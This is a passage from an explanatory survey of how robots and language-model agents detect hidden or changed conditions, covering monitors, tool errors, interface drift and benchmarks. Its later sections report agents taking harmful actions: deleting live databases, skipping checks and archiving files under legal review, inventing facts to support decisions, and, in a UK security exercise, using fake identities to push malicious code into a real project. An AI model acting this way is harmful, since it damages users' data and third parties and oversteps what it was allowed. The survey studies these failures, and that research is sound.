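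A slower option is to collect data in the new conditions and retrain. Dai and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of movement on the real robot under each condition, fitted a neural network to predict how the robot moves, and retrained the policy using that network as a simulator. The original policy failed all five trials with a 15 kg payload and all five on oil. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five with the payload and all five on oil. However, people, not the robot, had to notice the new condition and decide to collect data.

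### Conditions that the current motion doesn't reveal

All these methods infer a hidden condition from its effect on the robot's movement, so they can't detect it while it has no effect. A robot standing still behaves the same on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25 as on one with a coefficient of 0.9, because its feet aren't pushing hard enough to slip on either. RMA's estimate changed on the oil only after the robot had begun to slip. Similarly, an agent that only archives records never learns whether a server is live.

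Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*. Suppose that the next state is f(x_t, a_t; θ) plus random noise with variance σ², where θ is the unknown quantity. For a single θ and a single measured output, the information from a run is

F(θ) = (1/σ²) · Σ over t of (∂f/∂θ)²,

and the variance of any unbiased estimate of θ is at least 1/F(θ). The derivative ∂f/∂θ measures how much the next state would change if θ were slightly different. If it is zero throughout the run, F is zero and the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong, however long the run lasts.

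Gentle movement, for example, barely tests a motor's strength. Sobanbabu and colleagues model a real motor's torque as κ·tanh(commanded torque / κ), where κ is roughly the motor's maximum torque. The table compares two motors with invented values of κ.

| Commanded torque | Weak motor, κ = 20 | Strong motor, κ = 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.993 | 1.997 | 0.004 |
| 25 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 3.5 |

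The evidence for distinguishing the two motors grows with the square of the difference between their responses, so one hard push gives as much evidence as about 900,000 gentle ones. In practice, a robot that only walks gently will never detect that its motors are weak. This does no harm while it walks, but it may fall the first time it has to jump.

Sobanbabu and colleagues therefore choose movements that help measure the robot's physical quantities. They first estimate these quantities from ordinary movement, then use the estimates to find a sequence of commands that should produce the most information, and estimate again. The chosen commands made the robot move faster and jump off all four feet more often. A policy trained with the first estimates tracked commands to tilt the body only 4% better than the original policy, probably because the earlier movements had depended little on the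 relevant quantities. With the second estimates, the improvement was 27%.

Hard movements can also damage a robot. The researchers limited this risk by choosing commands for an existing walking policy instead of controlling the joints directly.

A robot can move in informative ways and still misjudge its environment if the model is wrong. In a simulated test by Dai and colleagues, a standard method estimated a floor's friction coefficient at 0.89 when it was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time. Their own method adapted successfully using the same recordings, so the recordings probably contained the necessary information.

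### Monitors that raise an alarm

A monitor runs alongside a policy and checks whether the robot is moving as expected. Munn, Tidd and colleagues built one that checks a humanoid robot's sensors 50 times a second (*RAPT*, 2026).

The monitor is a neural network that learns from normal movement in simulation. In one task, it predicts the next sensor readings from the previous readings and action. In the others, it compresses the recent readings, including the current ones, and tries to reconstruct the current ones, which works badly for movements unlike those in training. Either way, it gives an expected value m_i and a variance v_i for each sensor channel i. If the actual reading is o_i, the channel's score is its negative log-likelihood,

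s_i = ½ · [ln(2π·v_i) + (o_i − m_i)² / v_i].

The variance makes the score stricter for channels that are normally steady. An error of 0.3 adds 4.5 to the score if the channel's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.3.

The researchers set the thresholds by recording normal movement. The monitor then raises an alarm if any channel's score exceeds its highest recorded value by more than five standard deviations, or if the average over all channels exceeds its own limit. Checking channels separately matters because a fault in one joint can raise the average too little to trigger an alarm.

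If the monitor's thresholds come from a recording made in simulation, it can flag the difference between the simulator and the real robot. If they come from a recording of the real robot, any constant difference counts as normal and the monitor flags only new changes. Unlike the CUSUM rule, the monitor needs no model of the changed environment, but for the same reason its alarm doesn't identify what changed.

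Munn and colleagues measure the share of abnormal runs that trigger an alarm (the true positive rate) and the share of normal runs that do (the false positive rate). Both rates are needed because a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every abnormal run. In simulation, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs, the monitor detected 72% of abnormal runs, compared with 38% for the best alternative. On the real robot, it detected 56 of 63 abnormal runs, which included pushes, payloads, delays and motor faults, and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since one false alarm in 15 is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 32%.

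Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random abnormal example scores higher than a random normal one. In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026), a simple average of prediction errors reached 0.982 on recordings of a pushing task, better than two more elaborate scores. But the abnormal examples were artificially altered recordings, and a high area doesn't guarantee good detection when false alarms must be very rare. The paper also points out that combining several warning signs into one score can hide whether a movement contradicts the model's predictions, which would suggest that the dynamics have changed, or is merely unlike the recorded movements.

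This kind of monitor detects a change but doesn't adapt to it. The humanoid responds to an alarm with a fixed reaction, such as stopping or falling in a controlled way. A language model later diagnoses the cause from the sensor records and a camera image. In a test on 16 cases that the monitor had already detected, the model chose the right cause from 21 categories in 12 of them.

An unfamiliar environment can also make a monitor's output wrong. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) tests a monitor that judges whether a robot can still stop safely. The monitor remained reliable when joint damping and motor settings changed, but it was sensitive to ground friction outside its training range. On a very grippy floor, the feet can't slide slightly to absorb the robot's momentum, so an emergency stop can tip it over.

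## Tool errors and changed interfaces in language-model agents

A software agent often gets a clearer sign of trouble than a slipping robot does, because a failed command usually returns an error message. The cause may be a renamed tool, a removed parameter, a service that times out or a missing permission. These problems are easy to detect but harder to diagnose, because the same message can have several causes.

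A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*. The model writes the name of a tool and a value for each parameter, and a program runs the tool and returns the result or error to the model as text. The model's only information about a tool comes from its *interface*, which consists of its name, description and a *schema* that lists the parameters and their types.

### One error message, four causes

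Suppose an agent tries to archive a table called orders_2019, and the service returns "404 Not Found". The agent may have misspelled the name, or somebody may have renamed the table. The service may be restarting and may not have loaded its full list of tables yet. Or the table may exist but be hidden from the agent's account, since some services return "not found" instead of "forbidden" to avoid revealing which tables exist.

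| Cause | Same call a minute later | Tables the account can see | Name in earlier successful calls | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Fails | Include the correct spelling | Spelled differently | Correct the name |
| Passing fault | Probably succeeds | Incomplete, then complete again | The same | Wait and repeat the call |
| Renamed table | Fails | Include an unfamiliar name | The same | Confirm it is the same table, then use the new name |
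| Missing permission | Fails | Include nothing similar | The same, or no earlier calls | Stop and ask for access |

No single check distinguishes all four causes. Repeating the call identifies only a temporary fault. The agent can then use the list of tables to tell a missing permission from a wrong name, and the log to tell whether the name was once correct. A deleted table would look the same as a missing permission, so in that case the agent has to ask someone who can see all the tables.

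One or two retries are usually enough to tell a passing fault from a lasting one. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% probability that the fault is passing, and a passing fault has a 90% chance of clearing each minute. By Bayes' rule, that probability drops to 13% if the call fails again a minute later, and to 1.5% if it fails again a minute after that. If some passing faults last for hours, each failed retry is weaker evidence of a lasting one.

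Retrying can also do harm. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, point out that a timeout doesn't prove the operation failed. The service may have finished the work and lost only the reply, so an agent that repeats a payment may pay twice. The agent should check whether the payment went through before trying again.

Many error messages don't include the cause of a failure, and better ones would help agents. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of tool servers in which machine-readable fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never included a cause or a fix.

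### What AgentRobustBench changes

In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks with known correct tool calls from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways. Each alteration imitates a fault that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub or that earlier research measured, though four of the 22 do so only loosely.

| Category | What changes | Typical fall in accuracy |
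|---|---|---|
| Observation (4 types) | Typos in the request, or different wording in the request or the tools' descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action (6 types) | An extra tool has the same name as the right one, or a similar name and a different purpose | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward (6 types) | Tool names, and text about cost or speed | About 40 points |
| Transition (6 types) | An error message replaces the result of the first call | About 30 points |

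The drops are in percentage points, averaged over the types in each category. Typos alone lowered the models' scores by 3 to 13 points, while rewording barely lowered most models' scores. Some typos changed information the agent needed. One turned a patient's name into "Jonh", which made the correct argument unclear.

In a typical case from the "reward" category, the user asks for a cost-effective option, and the agent can choose between two similar tools. One has a name ending in "Budget", but its description lists a higher cost. No real fee changes, and neither does the rule for success. Models often relied on the name even though they could have read the description, so this is a failure to use visible information rather than a hidden condition.

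Two of the six reward types use an odd rule about which tool is correct. In one task, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the tool country_info.capital would normally be correct. The altered version keeps that tool but adds another called cou_info.cap, and only the new one counts as correct. No model scored above 22% on either type. These two types lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini by 60 points, compared with an average of 13 for the other four types, so they account for much of its large "reward" loss.

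The task sets also differ. The reward tests use 116 tasks each on average, but Zhou and colleagues compare the results with accuracy on all 199 unaltered tasks. Some of the fall could come from a harder mix of tasks in the reward tests.

### When the benchmark rewards a retry

For the runtime errors, Zhou and colleagues intercept the model's first tool call, return a fixed error message, and score what the model does next. A correct call gets full credit, while stopping or asking the user for help gets none, whatever the error was.

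| Error message | Accuracy of o4-mini | Sensible response in practice |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 71% | |
| Unreadable response | 67% | Repeat the call if that is safe |
| Timeout | 62% | Check whether the work was done, then repeat |
| Server error | 61% | Repeat the call if that is safe |
| Output doesn't match the schema | 52% | Repeat once, then check for a changed interface |
| Invalid or expired credentials | 10% | Renew the credentials or ask the user |
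| Too many requests this minute | 7% | Wait, then repeat |

The last two errors account for about three quarters of the model's drop in accuracy. Its accuracy fell by an average of only 10 points on the other four, compared with 28 across all six. Immediately retrying a call with expired credentials is usually pointless, so a low score on that error may partly reflect good judgement.

The benchmark doesn't really test withdrawn parameters either. Zhou and colleagues' overview describes the schema error as a message that a parameter is no longer valid, but the message they send is about the tool's output.

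Other failures were clearly mistakes. A small model with 3 billion parameters had the user's access token and called the right tool to look up a bank balance. When the call timed out, the model asked the user for the token again, as if the token had been the problem. The same model recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of tasks, but in only 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times.

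Larger models weren't reliably better. Runtime errors cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 38 points and Qwen3-8B's by 29. The accuracy figures are a poor guide to the best current models, because all the models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Twenty of the 21 had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, including two that Zhou and colleagues trained with their method, ToolRL-DR. The other was o4-mini, from 2025.

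"Observation" also means different things in different benchmarks. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models in *ToolRobustBench* and found that altered tool outputs, which they count as observations, hurt performance most. AgentRobustBench's observation category alters only requests and descriptions, so the small losses in that category don't show that models can handle bad data from a tool.

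In longer tasks, breaking the user's constraints may be a bigger problem than tool errors. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in an environment that has 5,571 tools and can inject timeouts, expired sessions and changed deadlines. The models planned well but often failed in execution, more because they broke the user's constraints than because they called tools wrongly.

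### How the error reaches the model

Whether a model retries also depends on where the error appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues sort errors by whether the right response is to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. They leave a fourth group, which includes missing files, unclassified because the right response depends on context.

When a tool's reply contained a temporary error, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never repeated it.

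Woo and colleagues then compared this with four other ways to present the failure. They either added a sentence of advice to the tool's reply or wrote a note in a user message containing the failed call, the error and the advice. When they used a note, they either kept the original failed call in the conversation or deleted it. For a temporary error, the advice was "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

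In tests of 13 open models, deleting the failed call made Llama models much worse at stopping when they should. Keeping the call and adding the note as a new user message avoided this problem. Averaged over models in artificial tasks, keeping the call worked about as well as deleting it, although it wasn't the best choice for every model.

The researchers built this format into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. They measured no gain on 24 tasks from Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that also includes silent data corruption.

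These results show models following advice rather than diagnosing errors, because the note tells the model what to do. The software has to guess the kind of error from the message, and it adds no advice when the message is ambiguous. A program that knew the exact kind of fault did even better, so a correct diagnosis helps beyond the effect of the message's format.

### Telling a passing fault from a lasting change

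*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what tools do by trying them. It replaces the names of 28 tools with meaningless codes and gives the agent five tasks in a row, such as finding a damaged log file. The agent has to discover what each code does and remember it for later tasks.

Between tasks, some codes swap functions, which imitates a lasting change to an interface. Valid calls sometimes return a timeout, which imitates a passing fault. Some tasks must also be finished within a few steps. The agent should keep its beliefs and try again after a timeout, but after a swap it should discard only the outdated beliefs.

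An agent can work out a swap efficiently because the codes change places in a cycle. Suppose code A used to read files, B listed folders and C tested network connections. The agent now needs to read a file, but A lists folders. That was B's old function, so B must have changed too, and the agent tries it next. If B now tests connections, the agent tries C, which reads files. At each step the agent tries the code that used to do what the last one just did, so it can ignore codes outside the cycle.

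The agents rarely did this. Some kept testing beliefs that the results had already contradicted, and others tried every code in turn. More reasoning effort raised completion rates, but mostly because the agents searched for longer. The table shows how often agents completed all five tasks.

| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% | 100% |
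| Meaningless codes | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Codes that swap functions | 23% | 100% | 90% |
| Codes with random timeouts | 26% | 100% | 85% |
| Codes with step limits | 19% | 70% | 65% |
| All three difficulties | 3% | 0% | 25% |

About two thirds of the fall from 93% to 3% comes from the meaningless codes alone, before anything changes. The strongest models also coped well with either swaps or timeouts. They did badly when all three difficulties were combined, but that condition includes the step limit, so we can't conclude that they confused temporary faults with lasting changes. The score also requires completing all five tasks, which Claude Sonnet 5 never did in that condition, although it solved 2.85 of them on average.

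External memory helped somewhat, raising the completion rate by an average of 14 points across four models when codes swapped functions. But agents had to delete old notes regularly, because outdated ones could make a wrong belief persist.

### Repairing calls after an interface changes

Real tools usually keep meaningful names, and a changed interface often comes with a new schema that software can check. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) uses this information to repair calls without retraining the model. The paper defines *interface drift* as changes to a tool's description, parameters or neighbouring tools that don't change what the tool does.

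Suppose the archiving tool's parameter "before" is now called "cutoff_date", but an old example in the description still uses "before". The repair layer, SchemaShield-Lite, works as follows:

1. It shows the model every tool in the same compact format, with the current required parameters and their types.
2. The model copies the old example and writes a call with "before". A validator compares the call with the schema and reports that "cutoff_date" is missing.
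3. If the call doesn't name a tool at all, the layer asks the model to choose again from the available tools.
4. The model gets one chance to repair the call. It sees the task, the tool's current format, the failed call and the list of errors. Where the model's provider allows it, the layer also forces the model to use the chosen tool.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the layer mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. When the interfaces had changed, repair raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813 on 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, and from 0.580 to 0.805 on 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-BENCH tasks that the model had solved before the change but failed after it, and 33 of 45 such tasks on BFCL. In both tests, it broke no calls that were already correct.

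Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the model its specific errors, rather than from the second attempt alone. In separate runs on BFCL, repeating the same prompt raised accuracy only from 0.590 to 0.610. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tools gave 0.625, while the full repair gave 0.795. Step 3 also helped. Without it, the layer couldn't repair calls that named no tool, and accuracy reached only 0.725.

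Of the 45 BFCL tasks that repair fixed, the model had already failed 12 with the original interface, so some of the improvement was unrelated to changed interfaces. Repair also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used on BFCL by 47% and, in a later run, added about 3.5 seconds per task on average.

The validator can't detect a call that has the right form but the wrong content. If the agent archives everything before 2029 instead of 2019, the call still passes because the date is valid. With changed interfaces, 22 of the 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 11 of the 84 on BFCL passed validation. The interface change caused few of these undetected errors. Among tasks the model had solved before the change, only 2 of 22 failures on DICE-BENCH and none on BFCL passed validation.

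The layer also depends on an accurate schema. If a service renames a parameter but doesn't update its published schema, the layer will accept the outdated call and reject the correct one. Because it checks only the call, it can't detect a timeout or a missing permission. Of the four causes of "404 Not Found", it could help with a misspelling or a new name only if the schema lists the valid table names.

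To check that the study's artificial changes were realistic, the researchers compared them with 11 changes that the software companies Notion and Stripe had announced. Six matched directly, three were similar, and two were larger redesigns that the study doesn't cover. Most of the damage came from extra tools with similar descriptions, not from renamed parameters.

### The right value in the wrong language

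A validator that checks only types will accept a city name in Chinese characters as a text parameter, but a service that stores its cities in English may not recognise it. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated requests from BFCL into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and left the tools in English. Liu and colleagues use the results as an example of the gap between benchmarks and real use. The table shows the share of wrong calls.

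| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |

When requests were in Chinese or Hindi, models often understood them and chose the right tool, but copied values into the tool call without translating them into English. To confirm this, Luo and colleagues kept those values in English and translated only the rest of the request. Errors fell sharply, and some models did as well as they did with requests entirely in English. In Igbo, models copied fewer words but misunderstood more requests.

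Instructing models to write all values in English reduced the problem, but they didn't always comply. Translating the request before the call, or the values after it, usually worked better for Chinese and Hindi. None of these remedies brought errors down to the level seen with English requests, partly because translation changed the wording and the test required exact matches. For example, a model might have to produce "queen-size bed" from a Chinese phrase that means only "a large bed". Some of the values counted as errors might therefore work in a system that accepts different wording.

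Translating tool descriptions instead of the request can also cause errors. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success fell from 0.68 with descriptions in English to 0.55 with descriptions in five languages. Newer models still make language errors. *BabelArena* (2026) analyses 1,600 failed runs by models including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Language errors made up a larger share of failures in Tamil than in the other languages tested, and most of them occurred in tool use.

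A fixed rule to use English wouldn't solve the problem. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) counts a value as correct when it is in the user's language, the opposite of Luo and colleagues' rule. Either rule can be right, because a Chinese hotel service may list Beijing only in Chinese characters and an American one only in English. If the interface doesn't specify which language it accepts, that language is a hidden condition. The agent can identify it by searching for a well-known hotel in both languages, which is safe because a search changes nothing.

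## Conditions that produce no error message

If an agent searches for a hotel in the wrong language, the service may return an empty list instead of an error. The agent then tells the user that no such hotel exists, and neither has a reason to doubt it. Silent conditions like this are harder to handle than a timeout or a missing permission because the service responds normally and usually can't report that the agent should have chosen a different command.

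When a hidden condition produces no error message, the agent has to look for it before acting or check the result afterwards. Either way, it needs an observation that would differ between the environment where it learned the behaviour and the new one. For example, if the agent wants to delete 4,000 old rows and doesn't know whether the database is live, it needs to observe something that would be different if the database were live.

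| Observation | Test copy | Live database | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the delete command | 4,000 rows removed | 4,000 rows removed | No |
| List of rows after the deletion | Old rows gone | Old rows gone | No |
| Time of the latest write, before the deletion | Weeks ago | Seconds ago | Yes |
| Complaints in the following days | None | Several | Yes, but too late |

If an agent deletes rows, listing the remaining ones afterwards confirms only that the command did what the agent asked. Checking afterwards works better if the agent can undo the action. If it archives the rows instead, it can restore them when someone's report stops working.

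### Requests that leave something out

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents look for facts that the user didn't mention. It has 205 tasks in which an agent operates a simulated iPhone. A language model simulates the phone, using a file that lists the state of each app and the result of each action. The agent can't read this file, but it can query the apps one at a time. The instructions for generating the tasks call for wrong actions that succeed without an error message and cause a failure only in the final grading.

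In one task, a user wanted captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions in the phone's settings. But the phone was sending its audio to an Apple TV in the room, which has its own caption settings, so the agents had changed the wrong device. A single query for the playback device would have revealed this. Gemini 3 Flash made that query first and then turned on captions on the Apple TV. Across eight models, agents failed to check the playback device in 73% of tasks of this type.

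In another task, the agent must archive old documents, some of which are still awaiting legal review. The agent can tell which ones by reading each file's details, but 68% of agents skipped this check and archived those files along with the obsolete ones.

Agents also stopped checking too early. When two people wanted to share a pair of earphones, 89% of agents turned on mono audio so that each earphone would play the full sound. Only 11% also centred the left-right balance, which was set so that one earphone would be much louder than the other. The query that shows whether mono audio is on also shows the balance, so any agent that ran it received both settings.

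The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3p1, in 27.3%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of a task's requirements. Longer reasoning raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

These rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and they didn't let agents ask the user questions. The models are also older than the best ones of late 2026. The analysis of individual failures is more informative than the totals, because it covers cases where the agent could have found the missing fact with an action it already had.

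### Acting on a claim without checking it

An agent that inspects its environment may find a false statement about the condition it needs to know. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address. The agent reads a notice that this address is out of use and that it should use another. It uploads the report to the other address and tells the user that the job is done, although the original address still works.

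Sheng and colleagues call this an *evidence-grounding defect*. The agent treats a claim as sufficient reason to act, doesn't compare it with other current evidence it could access, and takes the wrong action.

EnvTrustBench is a benchmark that starts from 11 scenarios. For each one, a program generates the agent's files, the outside sources the agent can consult, the instruction, and an automatic test of the result. Every case has a correct action, a wrong action supported by a misleading claim, and at least one way to find out which action is correct.

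In one scenario, the agent has to choose a backup for a practice restoration. The request, the register of backups and the safety rules all point to the current backup. According to a note, this backup is incomplete and an older one should be used instead. The agent writes its choice to a file, which produces no error whichever backup it names.

The researchers generated five cases per scenario and ran each case five times on 14 agents, for a total of 3,850 runs. Each agent pairs a language model with a program, such as Claude Code or Codex, that carries out the model's commands. The agents took the wrong action in 3,206 runs (83.3%). The table shows the error rates of five agents, and each single-scenario figure is based on 25 runs.

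| Agent | All 11 scenarios | Approving a database migration | Choosing billing records | Choosing a login component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Codex with Qwen3.6-Plus | 67.3% | 92% | 80% | 8% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.4% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

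The agent with the lowest overall error rate was always right about the migration but always wrong about the billing records. It could evidently check a claim but didn't do so consistently.

Sheng and colleagues examined one of the agent's successes in detail. The agent found an already downloaded helper script that supposedly authorised the migration. It read the script without running it, saw that running it would overwrite the decision file, and looked up who had the authority to approve the change. It then recorded that only a rehearsal of the migration could go ahead. It did the same in all five runs of this case.

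The overall rate of 83.3% comes from a stress test, and Sheng and colleagues warn against reading it as a failure rate for agents in real use. Every run contained a misleading claim, so the results don't show how often the agents would have gone wrong without one. The generator also used the results of earlier runs to design later cases, which may have made the later cases harder.

Many of the misleading claims are about a change that hasn't happened, such as an address going out of use. An agent that revised its plan at every sign of change would do badly on these cases. An agent has to find out whether the environment has changed, treating a notice as only one piece of evidence.

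Sheng and colleagues inspected four open-source agent programs and found that all four can restrict which commands an agent runs, for example by asking the user for approval, but none forces the agent to verify a claim before relying on it. Approval alone may not be enough, because a person who approves a restoration also has to know which backup is right. They suggest that these programs should record the source and age of each claim, and should require a second source before the agent acts on anything that could have changed. They didn't test any of the remedies they propose.

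### Guidance that no longer fits

Agents often work from manuals, recipes or records of how somebody did the task before. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when such guidance is wrong, incomplete or out of date. Its benchmark, MIRAGE, includes navigation, cooking, a dungeon game and tasks on realistic websites. The goal never changes, and every task remains solvable.

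One set of tests keeps the guidance the same and changes the environment. For example, an agent follows an instruction, from a manual written in summer, to turn left after green firs and a dense cluster of red bushes. In winter, the agent reaches the right place and sees firs and dense bushes covered in snow. It decides these can't be the ones in the manual and walks on, failing to detect that the manual is out of date.

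In a cooking task, the guide tells the agent to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn there isn't ripe. The agent notices this and then finds corn in the store, but it doesn't revise its plan. It refuses to buy any because the guide says that corn comes from the farm.

The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

| Task | Accurate guidance | Guidance that no longer fits | No guidance |
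|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 85% | 65% | 30% |
| Cooking | 98% | 91% | Not tested |
| Dungeon game | 70% | 42% | 16% |

Outdated guidance was much better than none because most of it was still correct. An agent that discards a whole manual after finding one error loses useful information. Guidance that had never been correct could be worse than none. In the game, false weapon recipes cut the success rate to 12%.

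Fu and colleagues had mixed results when they warned the agent about the kind of error to expect and showed it an example of how to recover. When ingredients had gone missing from storage, the warning raised success in cooking from 48% to 60%. But when the guidance was accurate, the same kind of warning lowered success from 65% to 58%, because the agent second-guessed correct instructions. In the winter navigation task, success fell slightly, from 33% to 30%. A general warning doesn't help the agent tell whether its guidance is accurate, so better performance with wrong guidance comes with worse performance when the guidance is right.

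### Plans that depend on what the agent sees

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 tasks in simulated homes, where the right steps depend on details that the instruction leaves out. For example, an agent may have to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean, dirty or already full, and the sink may be empty or full of other things. At each turn, the agent writes a plan for the whole task, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The agent then sees new images and can change the rest of the plan.

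Normally the agent also learns whether its last action succeeded, though not why. In one variant, the researchers removed this signal, so the agent could notice a failed action only from the images. In another, they kept the signal and removed the images.

| Model | Images and signal | Images only | Signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | Not tested | 36.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 55.2% | 21.9% |
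| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 26.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 21.3% | 4.2% |

Kimi-K2.5 lost 13.6 percentage points when failures became silent, even though the images still showed the results of its actions. Explaining why an action had failed helped some models. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 23.4% to 41.2%, but Kimi-K2.5 gained nothing from the explanations when it had images. Qwen3-VL-235B did better with explanations and no images (38.3%) than with images and the plain signal (32.4%), so a good error message can hide an agent's poor use of what it sees.

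Some failures were errors of perception. GPT-4o mistook reflections for flames or for a mug, and models struggled to tell whether an object was in the agent's hand or on the table behind it. An agent that misreads a dirty plate as clean can't revise its plan, however good its planning is. Tupini and colleagues observed that once a model had made a wrong assumption, it often repeated an impossible action or got stuck in a short loop.

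### Finding useful information and ignoring it

An agent may also see the decisive fact and carry on as before. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, it was a command listed on the help page as returning the complete solution. The ranges below cover three models.

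| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw that a solution existed | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone, since the file could be a trap and copying an answer could be cheating. Engländer and colleagues therefore had a language model classify the written reasoning of two of the models in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no case where an agent suspected a trap, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of these runs. In at least 94%, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, so this doesn't completely rule out a learned reluctance to copy answers.

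The agents could use the solutions when prompted. One model, gpt-oss-120b, used the file in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs. This rose to 53% when the researchers asked the model, as soon as it found the file, whether anything it had observed could be relevant. When they told it to run the file, it did so 95% of the time.

Three settings affected how often agents followed up on what they saw:

- **Reasoning effort.** Among the Terminal-Bench runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the file, it used the file 18% of the time at low effort and 46% at high effort.
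- **Instructions.** Telling the agent to investigate every file it found raised use of the solution from 23% to 37%, compared with a basic prompt. It also raised success on the ordinary tasks, without planted solutions, from 40% to 44.5%.
- **Tools.** Adding a special tool for editing files made agents better at repairing software but less likely to open the solution. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with this tool start editing straight away instead of looking around.

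The editing tool's effect shows that a change can improve an agent's results in familiar conditions while making it less responsive to unexpected ones. The study didn't include the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

Other work attributes more of the problem to a failure to explore. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concludes that agents know little about their environments mainly because they explore too little, and less because they forget what they found. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) suggests that rewarding agents only for finishing tasks encourages this narrow exploration. The two explanations are compatible because some conditions take more exploration to find than others. A file in the working folder appears whenever the agent lists the folder's contents, but the phone's playback device appears only if the agent asks for it.

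More exploration doesn't guarantee better decisions, however. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight agents on 750 tasks that required gathering evidence from websites. Instructions on how to investigate improved the agents' investigations, but not their decisions when the evidence contradicted their first impression. In 12.6% of runs, the agents supported their decisions with invented facts.

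### When the system was live

The database losses at PocketOS and in the Prisma case show the same problem outside a benchmark. Records show which commands ran and what data was lost, but it is much less certain what the agent thought the database was. The agent's explanation afterwards may sound like a confession, but the model composes it largely from the same log that the developer can read. Reasoning that the agent wrote before running the command is better evidence, though it may also be incomplete.

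An agent that takes a harmful action on a live system may not have detected that the system was real, or it may have known and acted anyway. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent used fake online identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. The project's name shared a keyword with the exercise's fictional scenario, according to the security group Red Sky Alliance, so the agent may have taken it for part of the exercise. Better detection could have prevented the attempt only if the agent did make that mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting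 harm and said that the test conditions differed from the model's commercial use.

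## Testing agents by changing the environment and keeping the instruction

We can't tell from a single incident what the agent would have done if the software project had been fictional. Researchers can answer that kind of question with a controlled test, giving the same agent the same instruction in two environments that differ in one condition and comparing the results. The hard part is finding a condition that matters, because an agent can solve a command-line task in many ways.

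### How AGNI builds a pair of tasks

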